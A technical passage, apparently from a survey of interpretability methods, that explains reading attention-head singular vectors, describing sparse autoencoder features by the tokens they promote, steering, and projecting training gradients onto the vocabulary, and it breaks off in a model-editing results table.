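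### Reading singular vectors

Another way to summarise a head is to split W_VO into a few simple parts. The singular value decomposition writes it as

W_VO x = Σ_i σ_i (q_i · x) p_i

Each part works like a neuron without a non-linear function. It takes the input's component along q_i, multiplies it by the strength σ_i, and writes the result along p_i. The q_i are perpendicular to one another, and so are the p_i. A head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 such parts, so its table of 2.5 billion entries reduces to 64 pairs of token lists, with one list for q_i and one for p_i in each pair.

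The France and Italy head has only one part, with σ = 2.83, q = (0.71, −0.71) and p = (0, 1). France scores 0.71 on the input list and Italy −0.71, while Paris scores 1 on the output list and Rome −1. Both lists and both signs are needed to see the rule. The output list alone has Paris at the top and Rome at the bottom, but it doesn't show that France leads to Paris and Italy to Rome. Elhelo and Geva raise this objection to 2022 work that used a language model to label singular vectors without pairing inputs and outputs.

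The input and output sides are also easy to confuse. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies the method to an image and text model, treats the left singular vectors as the inputs and the right ones as the outputs. This is correct if vectors multiply the matrix from the left, but the sides swap if they multiply it from the right. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) projects the right singular vectors of heads in GPT-2 and Pythia to find the tokens a head encodes. Given the order of multiplication in its formula, these would be the input directions.

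The signs of p_i and q_i are arbitrary, because reversing both leaves the matrix unchanged. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) therefore treats the two directions of each singular vector as separate features. It describes each feature using the texts that activate it most instead of token lists.

A more serious problem arises when two parts have nearly the same strength. If a head turns countries into capitals and verbs into past tenses with equal values of σ, any rotation that mixes the two functions fits the matrix equally well, and tiny differences in the weights determine which one the calculation returns. Each list could mix capitals with past tenses even though the head handles them separately. The method also forces the directions to be perpendicular, which features in superposition need not be.

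The directions with the largest singular values are not always the most important. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, trained a mask over the singular directions of every head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small, to find the smallest set that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, about 9% of the directions were enough to match the model's top prediction 77% of the time. The learned mask did better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values. In the name mover L9H6, the 7th direction separated names from verbs such as "went", and the 28th responded to names in general. The first direction mostly responded to the first token of the text, whatever it was.

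The 9% figure needs qualification because the other directions in the value-output and feed-forward matrices stayed in place. They carried values from a slightly altered prompt, so they could still supply everything the two prompts had in common. On a second task, predicting a larger number, 5% of the directions matched the model's top prediction only a third of the time.

*Small Singular Values Matter* gives another reason to look beyond the largest singular values. It compares the singular values of trained weight matrices with those expected from random matrices, and finds clear differences among the smallest values as well as the largest.

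*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) decomposes feed-forward weights in the same way and presents this as an alternative to training a sparse autoencoder. But a feed-forward layer has a non-linear function between its two matrices, so it lacks the fixed pairs of input and output directions that make the method informative for heads.

The unembedding matrix W_U also has singular vectors, which *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) turns into token lists. These lists matter for every other projection because W_U amplifies some directions more than others. If a vector has even a small component along the most amplified direction, the tokens for that direction can dominate its top-token list. Two unrelated heads may therefore have similar lists because of W_U.

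### Head subspaces and the projection kernel

Each head in GPT-2 Small can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and its query, key and value matrices each read from a 64-dimensional subspace. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares these subspaces and ignores how strongly a head uses each direction within them. This avoids the problem of equal singular values, because rotating the directions within a subspace doesn't change the subspace.

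The projection kernel measures how much two subspaces overlap. One first finds the smallest angle θ_1 between a direction in one and a direction in the other, then the smallest angle θ_2 among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. The kernel is

PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i

It is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two random subspaces in GPT-2 Small, it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3.

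A high value between one head's output and a later head's queries means that the first head writes where the second one reads. One of the S-inhibition heads has a high value with the name mover L9H6, as expected from the known circuit. When the paper used the overlaps to find the 36 heads with labelled roles among the model's 144, the average score was 0.395, where 1 is perfect and random ranking would give around 0.25. An older measure that takes the strength of each direction into account scored 0.265. For links from outputs to value matrices, however, three other measures did better than the projection kernel.

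The paper also gives each head a token list by measuring how much of each token's vector lies in the head's output subspace:

|P (u_t − ū)| / |u_t − ū|

where P projects a vector onto the subspace and ū is the mean token vector. L9H4 has personal pronouns at the top of its list, L8H5 has punctuation such as "?" and "!", and L10H6 has words to do with politics. Lists for early heads are harder to interpret.

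A length is never negative, so such a list can't distinguish a head that raises a token from one that lowers it. A name mover and a negative name mover that wrote to the same subspace would have identical lists. The list also doesn't show which inputs lead to which outputs. When the researchers looked at what the heads promoted on web text, they found nothing that helped explain the lists. For example, they say they don't know whether L10H6 makes political words more likely.

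### What a head in a middle layer receives

Token-pair tables assume that a token reaches the head as something like its embedding. This is true in the first layer. Further up, the vector at the position of token s is e_s + r_j, where r_j is the sum of everything that earlier components have added there. Because W_VO is linear, what the head adds to the logit of t when it attends to that position also has two parts:

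u_t · W_VO e_s + u_t · W_VO r_j

Apart from normalisation, the table gives the first part exactly and leaves out the second. The assumption is harmless only if the second part is small or favours the same tokens.

Using plain embeddings does not seem to be harmless in most models. Elhelo and Geva passed the embeddings through the first feed-forward layer before multiplying them by W_VO in every model except Llama-3.1 70B, where they got better results without this step. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they tested the name movers. So the successful tables mostly describe how heads respond to a processed version of each token.

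With this correction, the assumption holds up fairly well for value-output tables. The best evidence is the correlations for heads that attend only to the last word. Those heads received the real residual stream, including everything earlier layers had added, and the tables still predicted which heads would produce the related token. However, the prompts were short and neutral, and the test looked only for tokens the researchers had chosen in advance. Comparing the full top-token lists for e_s and for the real vector, one head at a time, would be more informative.

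In early layers, the bigger problem with the tables is probably on the output side, where heads write information for later components that W_U can't turn into meaningful tokens. Inputs to these layers are the closest to embeddings, so the tables should work best there if the main problem were the difference between embeddings and real inputs. But GPT-4o found patterns for only 20–60% of heads in the early and last layers, compared with 60–96% in between.

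The assumption fails when earlier heads have moved information between positions. For example, the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended to "a" was responding to information about Zambia, so the column for "a" in its table would not help predict its output.

Query-key tables are more exposed to this problem, because both the current position i and the source position j contain added material. For current token d and source token s, the attention score is

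(e_d + r_i) · W_QK (e_s + r_j)

which multiplies out to four terms, and the table covers only e_d · W_QK e_s. Elhage and colleagues made this kind of expansion for models with two layers and found that the other terms allow much more complex attention patterns. For instance, heads that continue repeated passages find the right position through r_j, where a first-layer head has recorded the preceding token. The name movers depend on r_i, which contains what the S-inhibition heads wrote. A query-key table for L9H6 would therefore omit the signal that makes it attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

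## Describing sparse autoencoder features by the tokens they raise

A head in a middle layer receives a mixture of what many earlier components wrote. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate such mixtures into features. Each feature has an encoder vector g_i, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector d_i, which the SAE uses to rebuild the original vector x:

z_i = σ(g_i · x + b_i)

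x ≈ b + Σ_i z_i d_i

The function σ sets most activations z_i to zero, and b_i and b are learned offsets. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors resemble a neuron's key and value, so researchers can study which texts make z_i large separately from how adding z_i d_i to the residual stream changes the output. Because the SAE is not part of the model, they study a feature's effect by adding a positive or negative multiple of d_i to the model's activations.

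### Descriptions from activating texts

Most published descriptions of SAE features cover only the texts that activate them. Researchers run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages where a feature is most active, and ask another language model to summarise what the passages have in common. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, works this way.

The summary can be too broad even as a description of what activates the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates descriptions from a feature's direction instead, lists a feature that Neuronpedia describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although the feature's strongest activations are all on the word "forever".

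The larger problem is that the texts that activate a feature may not show how it affects the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates mainly on text about business competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Together, these observations suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

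### VocabProj and TokenChange

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual method, which they call MaxAct, with two methods that start from the output. VocabProj is a vocabulary projection of the decoder vector,

W_U N(d_i)

where N is the final normalisation. A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and writes a description.

TokenChange measures the tokens' logits while the model runs. The researchers took 32 random text snippets of 32 tokens each, fixed the feature's activation at a high value m, and averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions:

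Δ(w) = average of [logit(w) with z_i = m − logit(w) in the normal run]

GPT-4o mini then described the feature from the 20 tokens at either end of the ranking. VocabProj measures only the direct effect of d_i, while TokenChange also includes its effect through later layers, at the strength the researchers chose.

Both methods require little computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2 2B, MaxAct needs about 140 times as much as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange, even with a fairly small text collection.

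They also tried projecting the encoder vector and using W_E instead of W_U. Projecting the decoder vector with W_U gave the best descriptions, although they judged this only by how well the descriptions predicted activating texts.

### How the descriptions were tested

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a feature's description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Each sentence's score was the feature's highest activation on any token in it, and the description passed if the first five sentences had a higher average score than the other five.

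An unrelated description would pass half the time if every sentence activated the feature at least slightly. Half is a reasonable chance level for ordinary neurons, which are rarely at exactly zero. But SAE features are inactive on most text, so an unrelated description will often produce two averages of zero, and a tie counts as a failure. The chance level for SAE features is therefore well below half, which explains how VocabProj could score only 6.3% on one set of GPT-2 features.

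For the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature's activation fixed at four different values. The researchers did the same with two randomly chosen features. They then gave GPT-4o mini the description and the three sets of texts and asked it to pick the set that matched. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. Most figures have a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus two to three points. For "combined sources", GPT-4o mini received the activating texts and both token lists at once. For "joined descriptions", the researchers put the three finished descriptions one after another.

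| Features | Test | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Combined sources | Joined descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | input | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 | 57.7 |
| | output | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, feed-forward | input | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 | 31.6 |
| | output | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward | input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 |
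| | output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | input | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 |
| | output | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 |

MaxAct is clearly better at predicting what activates a feature. The token-based methods have a smaller and less consistent advantage on the output test. VocabProj's advantage is about seven points on Gemma's residual-stream features, but the token-based methods have no advantage on the GPT-2 features in the table. The output test also somewhat favors these methods, because the judge's instructions were to look for literal words from the description, and strongly steered text tends to repeat the tokens at the top of the projection.

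The case for combining methods is stronger. On Gemma's residual-stream features, the better combination beat the best single method by about ten points on each test. Joining finished descriptions worked well on the output test but could do badly on the input test. Its input score on Gemma's feed-forward features was 31.6%, compared with 50.4% for MaxAct alone, even though the joined descriptions included the full MaxAct description. Presumably many of the sentences Gemini wrote were about the words the feature promotes and did not activate it.

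The same tests on neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct divide the methods in a similar way. On the input test, where chance is about 50%, VocabProj scored 71.2% and MaxAct scored 85.6%. On the output test, VocabProj scored 45.8%, higher than every other method, including the combined ones, so combining methods does not always help.

### How often the input and output differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, VocabProj gave a more general version of the same concept, and for another 23%, the two descriptions made sense together, as with business and war. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

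Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found even less agreement. They built an AI agent that writes a description of each side, tests both by running the model, and revises them for up to ten rounds. Among 215 features of Gemma-2-2B for which both descriptions passed, only 29.3% expressed the same concept on both sides.

| Relation | Share | Activates on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
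| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No clear connection | 7.0% | "progress" and its variants | British forms such as "whilst" |

The exact shares are uncertain, since two researchers who independently classified 40 features agreed on only 70% of them. "Different but related" is also a broad category, because most pairs of topics are related in some way. Still, both studies suggest that a description of the texts that activate a feature often doesn't predict the feature's effect well.

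Liu and colleagues also note that VocabProj has a bias that depends on the layer. In early layers, the projected tokens often resemble the ones that activate the feature, so the list repeats the input description. In middle layers, neither the activating texts nor the projection is reliable. In late layers, the list comes close to the real effect of steering.

### Reviving "dead" features

Token lists can also help find what activates a feature. Some features never activate on the texts researchers have collected, so the usual method can't describe them. These "dead" features make up as much as 29% of the total in some Gemma-2 SAEs.

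Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features and wrote prompts based on each feature's VocabProj and TokenChange results. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences, and another 1,450 prompts combined the listed tokens at random. Of the features tested, 62% of those in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in feed-forward layers activated on at least one prompt. One of the features that activated had a projection full of words about games and players, and it activated on a line about "Player Agency" and branching narratives.

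Most revivals used less natural prompts. In 73% of them, a prompt containing just a start-of-text marker and one token activated the feature, while a sentence written by Gemini did so in 12%. Models often behave unusually at the beginning of a text, and 1,600 prompts give a feature many chances to activate. Testing the same number of random-token prompts would show how much the lists contributed. The experiment does show that many features labelled dead can activate, so the label partly depends on which texts researchers used.

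### Comparing each vector with its own token matrix

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, return to the encoder projection that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had dropped. They calculate two token lists for each feature from the weights alone:

- input list: the dot product of g_i with every token's embedding in W_E
- output list: W_U N(d_i), as in VocabProj

The input list shows which tokens would activate the feature if their embeddings were in the residual stream, and the output list shows which tokens the decoder vector raises directly.

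To decide automatically whether a list is coherent, Liu and Deng use three measures:

- spelling similarity among the top ten tokens, which is 1 minus the number of single-character edits between two tokens divided by the length of the longer one, averaged over all pairs
- the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the top ten tokens
- the entropy of the top 100 scores after a softmax, which is low if a few tokens stand out

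The entropy measure, like the kurtosis that Avrahamy and colleagues used to split neurons, scores concentration regardless of meaning. The spelling measure gives higher scores to variants of one word. "Freezer" and "freezing" differ by three edits, which gives a similarity of 0.63, but "cold" and "ice" get 0. A list of different sports could therefore fail even though its theme is obvious to readers.

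A feature passes if it does better than a cut-off on all three measures. For output lists, the cut-offs are the median values in a layer two thirds of the way through the model. On average across layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. One passing feature has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens.

The figure of a quarter depends heavily on the cut-offs. With cut-offs at the median of each measure, 12.5% of features in the layer used to set them would pass if the three measures were unrelated, and 50% would pass if the measures were identical. When Liu and Deng raised the cut-offs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the average pass rate fell from about 50% to 10%.

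They also asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct whether the top five tokens of a feature shared one meaning. Its answers matched the automatic classification about 90% of the time or more. But the comparison left out borderline features, which passed only one or two of the three measures, and agreement on those would probably be lower.

### Depth patterns in tied and untied models

The pattern of pass rates across layers is more robust than the rates themselves. For output lists, it stayed nearly the same at every cut-off Liu and Deng tried.

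In the Gemma-2 models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. The input lists show much the same U-shape. This is unsurprising, because these models have tied embeddings and a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, almost no output lists pass in the first layers, but more than half do in the last. Input lists often pass in the first layers and almost never pass after the first third of the model.

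The Llama result suggests an explanation for the left side of Gemma's U-shape. Early features mostly represent tokens the model has just read, and in a model with tied embeddings, those tokens also appear in the output lists.

### Removing features

Liu and Deng checked the output lists by removing features. They took up to 100 passing features per layer, ran the model on the text that activated each one most, and subtracted z_i d_i at the position where the feature peaked. They then measured how much the logit of the feature's top token changed. As a control, they removed a same-layer feature that had failed all three measures, was active at the same position, and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length.

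| Model and layer | Median change, passing feature | Median change, control | Pairs where the passing feature had more effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across the 16 layers tested, the passing feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. This shows that a clear output list usually identifies a token whose score the feature affects, even when the effects of later layers are included.

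The control probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and Deng measured how both removals affected the passing feature's top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the control feature to affect. They also matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the activations. The passing feature was at its peak activation, while the control only had to be active, so z_i d_i could be much larger for the passing feature. It would be fairer to match the length of z_i d_i and test each feature on its own top token.

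The figures also give only the size of each change, so they don't show whether removing the feature lowered the token's logit, as the list predicts, or raised it. This matters most for features in early layers, because later components may reverse their direct effect.

### Features without a clear list

About three quarters of Gemma's features fail Liu and Deng's criteria. Some may have a theme that the spelling measure misses, and others may matter mainly to later components. Liu and Deng looked for features that affect attention in the next layer. For a head with query-key matrix W_QK, the score between feature i at the current position and feature j at an earlier one is, apart from normalisation,

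d_i · W_QK d_j / √(head size)

They applied a softmax over all features j and called feature i a "query specialist" if its ten highest-scoring partners received more than 95% of the attention in at least one head. By this definition, 53.8% of features were query specialists in Gemma-2-9B, 39.5% in Gemma-2-2B and 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. In every layer tested, for at least 93% of the specialist-control pairs, removing the specialist changed the relevant head's attention weights more than removing the control did.

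However, the softmax makes each feature compete with thousands of others, most of which would be inactive on any real text. The percentages measure what the weights make possible and are only weak evidence of how often a feature directs attention in practice.

The query specialists also come from the whole set of features, including those with clear token lists. In Gemma, features without clear lists tend to have higher attention scores, but the two groups' scores overlap a lot. So the experiment shows that token lists miss one kind of function, but not what most features without clear lists do. Some could act on feed-forward layers or on attention in later layers, which Liu and Deng did not test, and some could have no consistent function.

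### Correcting for frequent words

A feature's token list can also be unhelpful because the same tokens score highly for many features. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* that existing explanation methods have a frequency bias, which makes them emphasise linguistic patterns over concepts.

Their alternative is to choose words by mutual information, which here measures how much knowing the word helps identify the feature. Suppose that "the" scores 5 for each of two features, while "mortar" scores 4 for one and 0 for the other. Projection ranks "the" above "mortar" for both features. Mutual information ranks "mortar" higher because it points to one of the features, while "the" does not help tell them apart.

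This should give better labels for concepts, but it measures something slightly different from VocabProj. If a feature strongly raises "the", that is part of its effect on the output, even if hundreds of other features do the same. The list of words also depends on which other features the SAE contains, so the same decoder vector could get a different list in another SAE.

### Choosing features for steering

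Steering means changing a model's activations to push its text towards a concept. People often pick a feature whose activating texts match the concept, then find that amplifying it has little useful effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose two scores to avoid this, both based on the top 20 tokens of the decoder projection.

The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. With p for its probability, r for its rank and V for the size of the vocabulary, they calculate

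(1 − r/V) p

and subtract the value without steering. The result is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes a listed token almost certain.

In Gemma-2, features in early layers mostly have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in late layers show the reverse. Features in the middle layers tend to score low on both. One feature in layer 8 has variants of "primary" at the top of its token list, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if "primary" were the previous word. A feature for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With moderate amplification, the model writes a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

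Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a steered text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen features made no significant difference. The increase is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether steering produces the listed tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering, is a more independent test. A language model rates whether the text contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instruction, and the three ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

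| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered result with the published one. Their filtered scores were 86% higher than their own unfiltered scores in layer 20 and 21% higher in layer 31. The filtered score also leaves out concepts whose features did badly on the output score, while the published results for other methods cover all concepts. Asking the model for the concept still worked about twice as well.

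When Liu and colleagues applied the filter to a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, the results were slightly worse than without it, although they used a different judge and different rules for choosing the steering strength. Selecting features with the help of their agent's descriptions, which include measured output effects, improved the result by 23%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues, in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and found only a weak association between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it works for steering. They had more success selecting features by how much amplifying them changes the next-token distribution, a method that doesn't require a readable token list.

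### Whether strong steering is a fair test

Strong steering is a fair test of whether a feature is useful for steering, but a poor test of what it normally does. One reason follows from the final normalisation. Suppose that no later component reacts, and that s times the decoder vector d is added to the final residual-stream vector x. As s grows, x matters less and less, and

W_U N(x + s d) approaches W_U N(d)

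which is the VocabProj list. At high enough strength, steering with a late-layer feature will therefore agree with the projection whether or not the feature matters at its usual activation.

In the Paris and Rome example, the final vector is (2, 1) and Paris leads by 1.27. Let d be (0, −1), which favours Rome. With s = 0.2, Paris still leads by 1.05. With s = 10, Rome leads by 2.76, close to the lead of 2.83 that d gives on its own. If the feature's normal activation is 0.2, the strong test makes Rome the answer even though the feature normally reduces Paris's lead only slightly.

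Steering a feature in an earlier layer does affect the later components, but strong steering gives them inputs unlike those from any real text. Arad and colleagues calculate the output score by adding ten times the largest feature activation on the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a factor of 3 was already enough to fill the text with repeated tokens.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose steering strengths more carefully, using ones that changed the next-token predictions by a fixed, moderate amount. When they doubled the upper limit, one feature for buying made the model write "purchase" repeatedly. But half of their steered texts used negative activations, which SAE features with a ReLU-type function can't have. They also fixed the activation at every position, so a feature that normally responds to business competition was active regardless of the text's topic.

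To study a feature's normal function, it makes more sense to change the feature where it is already active and by an amount within its usual range. Removing it, as Liu and Deng did, meets both conditions, and Liu and colleagues measured logit changes in activating texts with a maximum factor of 2. For the business feature, the most informative test would be to remove it in sentences about trade disputes and see whether "war" becomes less likely relative to other plausible next words. If it did, the token list would describe an effect the feature has without a researcher amplifying it.

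## Gradients read as tokens

Vocabulary projection also works on the vectors that change a model's weights during training. Training starts from a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the target token t:

loss = −log p(t)

The backward pass then calculates the gradient layer by layer, from last to first. The gradient lists how much the loss would rise for a small increase in each weight. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) used projection to study what such a step adds to the weights of feed-forward layers.

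### One outer product per token

Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W to get y = W x. Its error vector δ contains the amount by which the loss would rise for a small increase in each entry of y. The weight in row a and column b multiplies x_b and adds the result to y_a, so its gradient is δ_a x_b. For the whole matrix, this gives the outer product

δ xᵀ

With x = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), the matrix has rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2). Every row is a multiple of x and every column is a multiple of δ, so the matrix has rank 1.

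A prompt of n tokens sends n vectors through the layer, and their outer products add up:

δ_1 x_1ᵀ + … + δ_n x_nᵀ

The rank of this sum is at most n. A feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 Medium has about 4 million weights, but its gradient for the six tokens of "Lionel Messi plays for" is built from just six inputs and six error vectors. Katz and colleagues measured the gradient's rank in GPT-2 models and Llama2-7B, using 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to a model's factual knowledge. The rank equalled the number of tokens over 98.5% of the time in every layer except the last, where it was 1 because only the vector at the final position can still affect the prediction.

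W_U can project only vectors as long as the residual stream. The first feed-forward matrix takes such a vector as its input, and the second produces one as its output, so Katz and colleagues project the inputs x_i for the first matrix and the error vectors δ_i for the second. For a neuron j with key k_j, value vector v_j and activation z_ij at token i,

gradient of k_j = Σ_i ε_ij x_i

gradient of v_j = Σ_i z_ij δ_i

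where ε_ij is the amount by which the loss would rise for a small increase in k_j · x_i. All 4,096 keys therefore have gradients made from the same six inputs, and all value vectors have gradients made from the same six error vectors.

### The error vector at the top of the model

The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is p(w) for a wrong token and p(t) − 1 for the target. Leaving out the final normalisation, the error vector for x_final is

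δ = Σ_w p(w) u_w − u_t

Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is the target. Then

δ = 0.6 u_1 + 0.3 u_2 − 0.9 u_3

If the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the scores from δ are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9, so the target, the third token, scores lowest. Gradient descent subtracts δ, which reverses the signs, so the update promotes the target and demotes the other two tokens. The tokens an update promotes are therefore the ones with the lowest scores.

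Tokens with vectors similar to the target's also move down the list. If u_1 and u_3 had a cosine similarity of 0.8, the first token's score would be 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.12, and the update would raise its logit even though it is a wrong answer.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, show how strong this mixing is. The error has one number per vocabulary token before it passes back through W_U, but only one per residual-stream dimension afterwards. In five model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, this step removed 95–99% of the error's norm. They examined what remained of the error for the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." The target token always kept the largest coefficient, but the update also promoted other tokens. When the target was "May", these included other months as well as "Might" and "Mayhem". For "1907", they included nearby years and the fragment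 "metry".

The mixing seems to ignore context, since "Might" makes no sense in a date. So if "Macron" appears next to "Paris" in a gradient's token list, the two tokens may just have similar vectors, and the model isn't necessarily learning anything about French politics.

### Imprint and shift

GPT-2 Medium completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona". Katz and colleagues ran one backward pass with "Paris" as the target and projected the vectors at each token. These are the results for layer 14:

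| Token | Highest tokens for the input x | Lowest tokens for the error vector δ | Length of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | comma, "the" | "Paris", "ienne" | 0.029 |
| ion | "fall", "fish", "wood" | "France", "ée", "É" | 0.035 |
| el | "Cruz", "McC", "Esp" | "Libyan", "Libya", "France" | 0.067 |
| Messi | "Jr", "Junior", "Sr" | "vu", "igmat", "tain" | 0.165 |
| plays | "football", "golf", "alongside" | "Paris", "hotels", "Merit" | 0.026 |
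| for | "Team", "team", "a" | "Paris", "Copenhagen" | 0.165 |

One step of gradient descent changes each neuron in two ways. For a single token, and with one matrix changing at a time, they are:

1. The key k_j changes by −η ε_j x. On the same input, k_j · x then changes by −η ε_j |x|². If a more active neuron would lower the loss, ε_j is negative and the step adds a copy of x to the key. If not, it subtracts one. Katz and colleagues call this the imprint.
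2. The value vector v_j changes by −η z_j δ. On the same input, the neuron's output z_j v_j changes by −η z_j² δ. Since z_j² can't be negative, every active neuron's output moves in the direction of −δ, towards the target. This is the shift.

At the word "for", the imprint changes how strongly neurons respond to an input that has "team" among its top tokens, and the shift moves the layer's output for that input towards "Paris". In the later layers of Llama2-7B, the error vector for the same edit has "Barcelona" and "Argentina" as its top tokens, so the step also pushes the output away from the model's previous top predictions.

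This correctly describes a gradient step, but the same algebra holds for any network with two such matrices. It doesn't show that a model normally stores facts in its feed-forward layers.

### Where the lists are readable

Across the 100 CounterFact prompts, the error vector at the last token had the target among its lowest-scoring tokens in most layers of the GPT-2 models and Llama2-7B. Error vectors at other tokens mostly did too, but less consistently, and the results were worse in the first few layers.

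The target is almost certain to appear in the upper layers. If the target was unlikely, the error vector at the top contains almost all of −u_t, and the residual stream carries that vector back to every earlier layer. Later components add other terms to the gradient as it passes back, so the target's appearance in the middle layers is more informative, because it shows that these terms don't obscure it there.

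Some lists are uninformative because the vector is close to zero. LayerNorm then returns little more than its own offset, so GPT-2's lists have the comma, "the" and "and" at the top and fragments such as "VIDIA" at the bottom, whatever the prompt. When Katz and colleagues first rescaled the vectors to a standard length, the target appeared in more of the lists. Length doesn't explain the "Messi" row in the table, though, because that error vector is as long as the one for "for" and its lowest tokens are still meaningless.

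In early layers, the error vector has also passed back through many components. At the last position it equals Jᵀδ, where δ is the error vector at the top and J is the Jacobian for that prompt. It is therefore a mixture of the vectors Jᵀu_w, which are Jacobian lens vectors computed for one prompt rather than averaged over many. Projecting it with W_U alone gives a readable list of tokens only if Jᵀu_w resembles u_w.

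In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how fast directions change in the forward pass of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They changed a feed-forward layer's output and compared the change with its effect at layer 8. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 for changes made one layer before layer 8 and 0.34 for changes made four layers before it. Readability also depends on the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

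This matters because some of the largest updates are in early layers. In GPT-2 XL, the longest error vectors were at the subject's tokens (such as "Messi") in early layers and at the last token somewhat before the middle of the model. The lists for the early-layer subject vectors are the hardest to trust.

### Editing with a forward pass

If the shift mostly adds the target's token vector, one should be able to edit a model without a backward pass. Katz and colleagues tested this with a method they call forward pass shifting. They run the prompt once, record the neuron activations z at the last token in one layer, and change the second feed-forward matrix by

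η u_t zᵀ

which adds η z_j u_t to each value vector. They applied it to layer 35 of GPT-2 XL, with one edit at a time for 1,000 CounterFact examples.

The comparison included three specialised editing methods. MEND uses a separately trained network to turn gradients into edits, ROME rewrites one feed-forward matrix, and MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. The table shows how often the new answer became the model's top prediction, both on the original prompt and on paraphrases. It also shows how often the model was still right about related facts that should not change, and it gives perplexity, where lower is better.

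| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Related facts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.2% | 93.6 |
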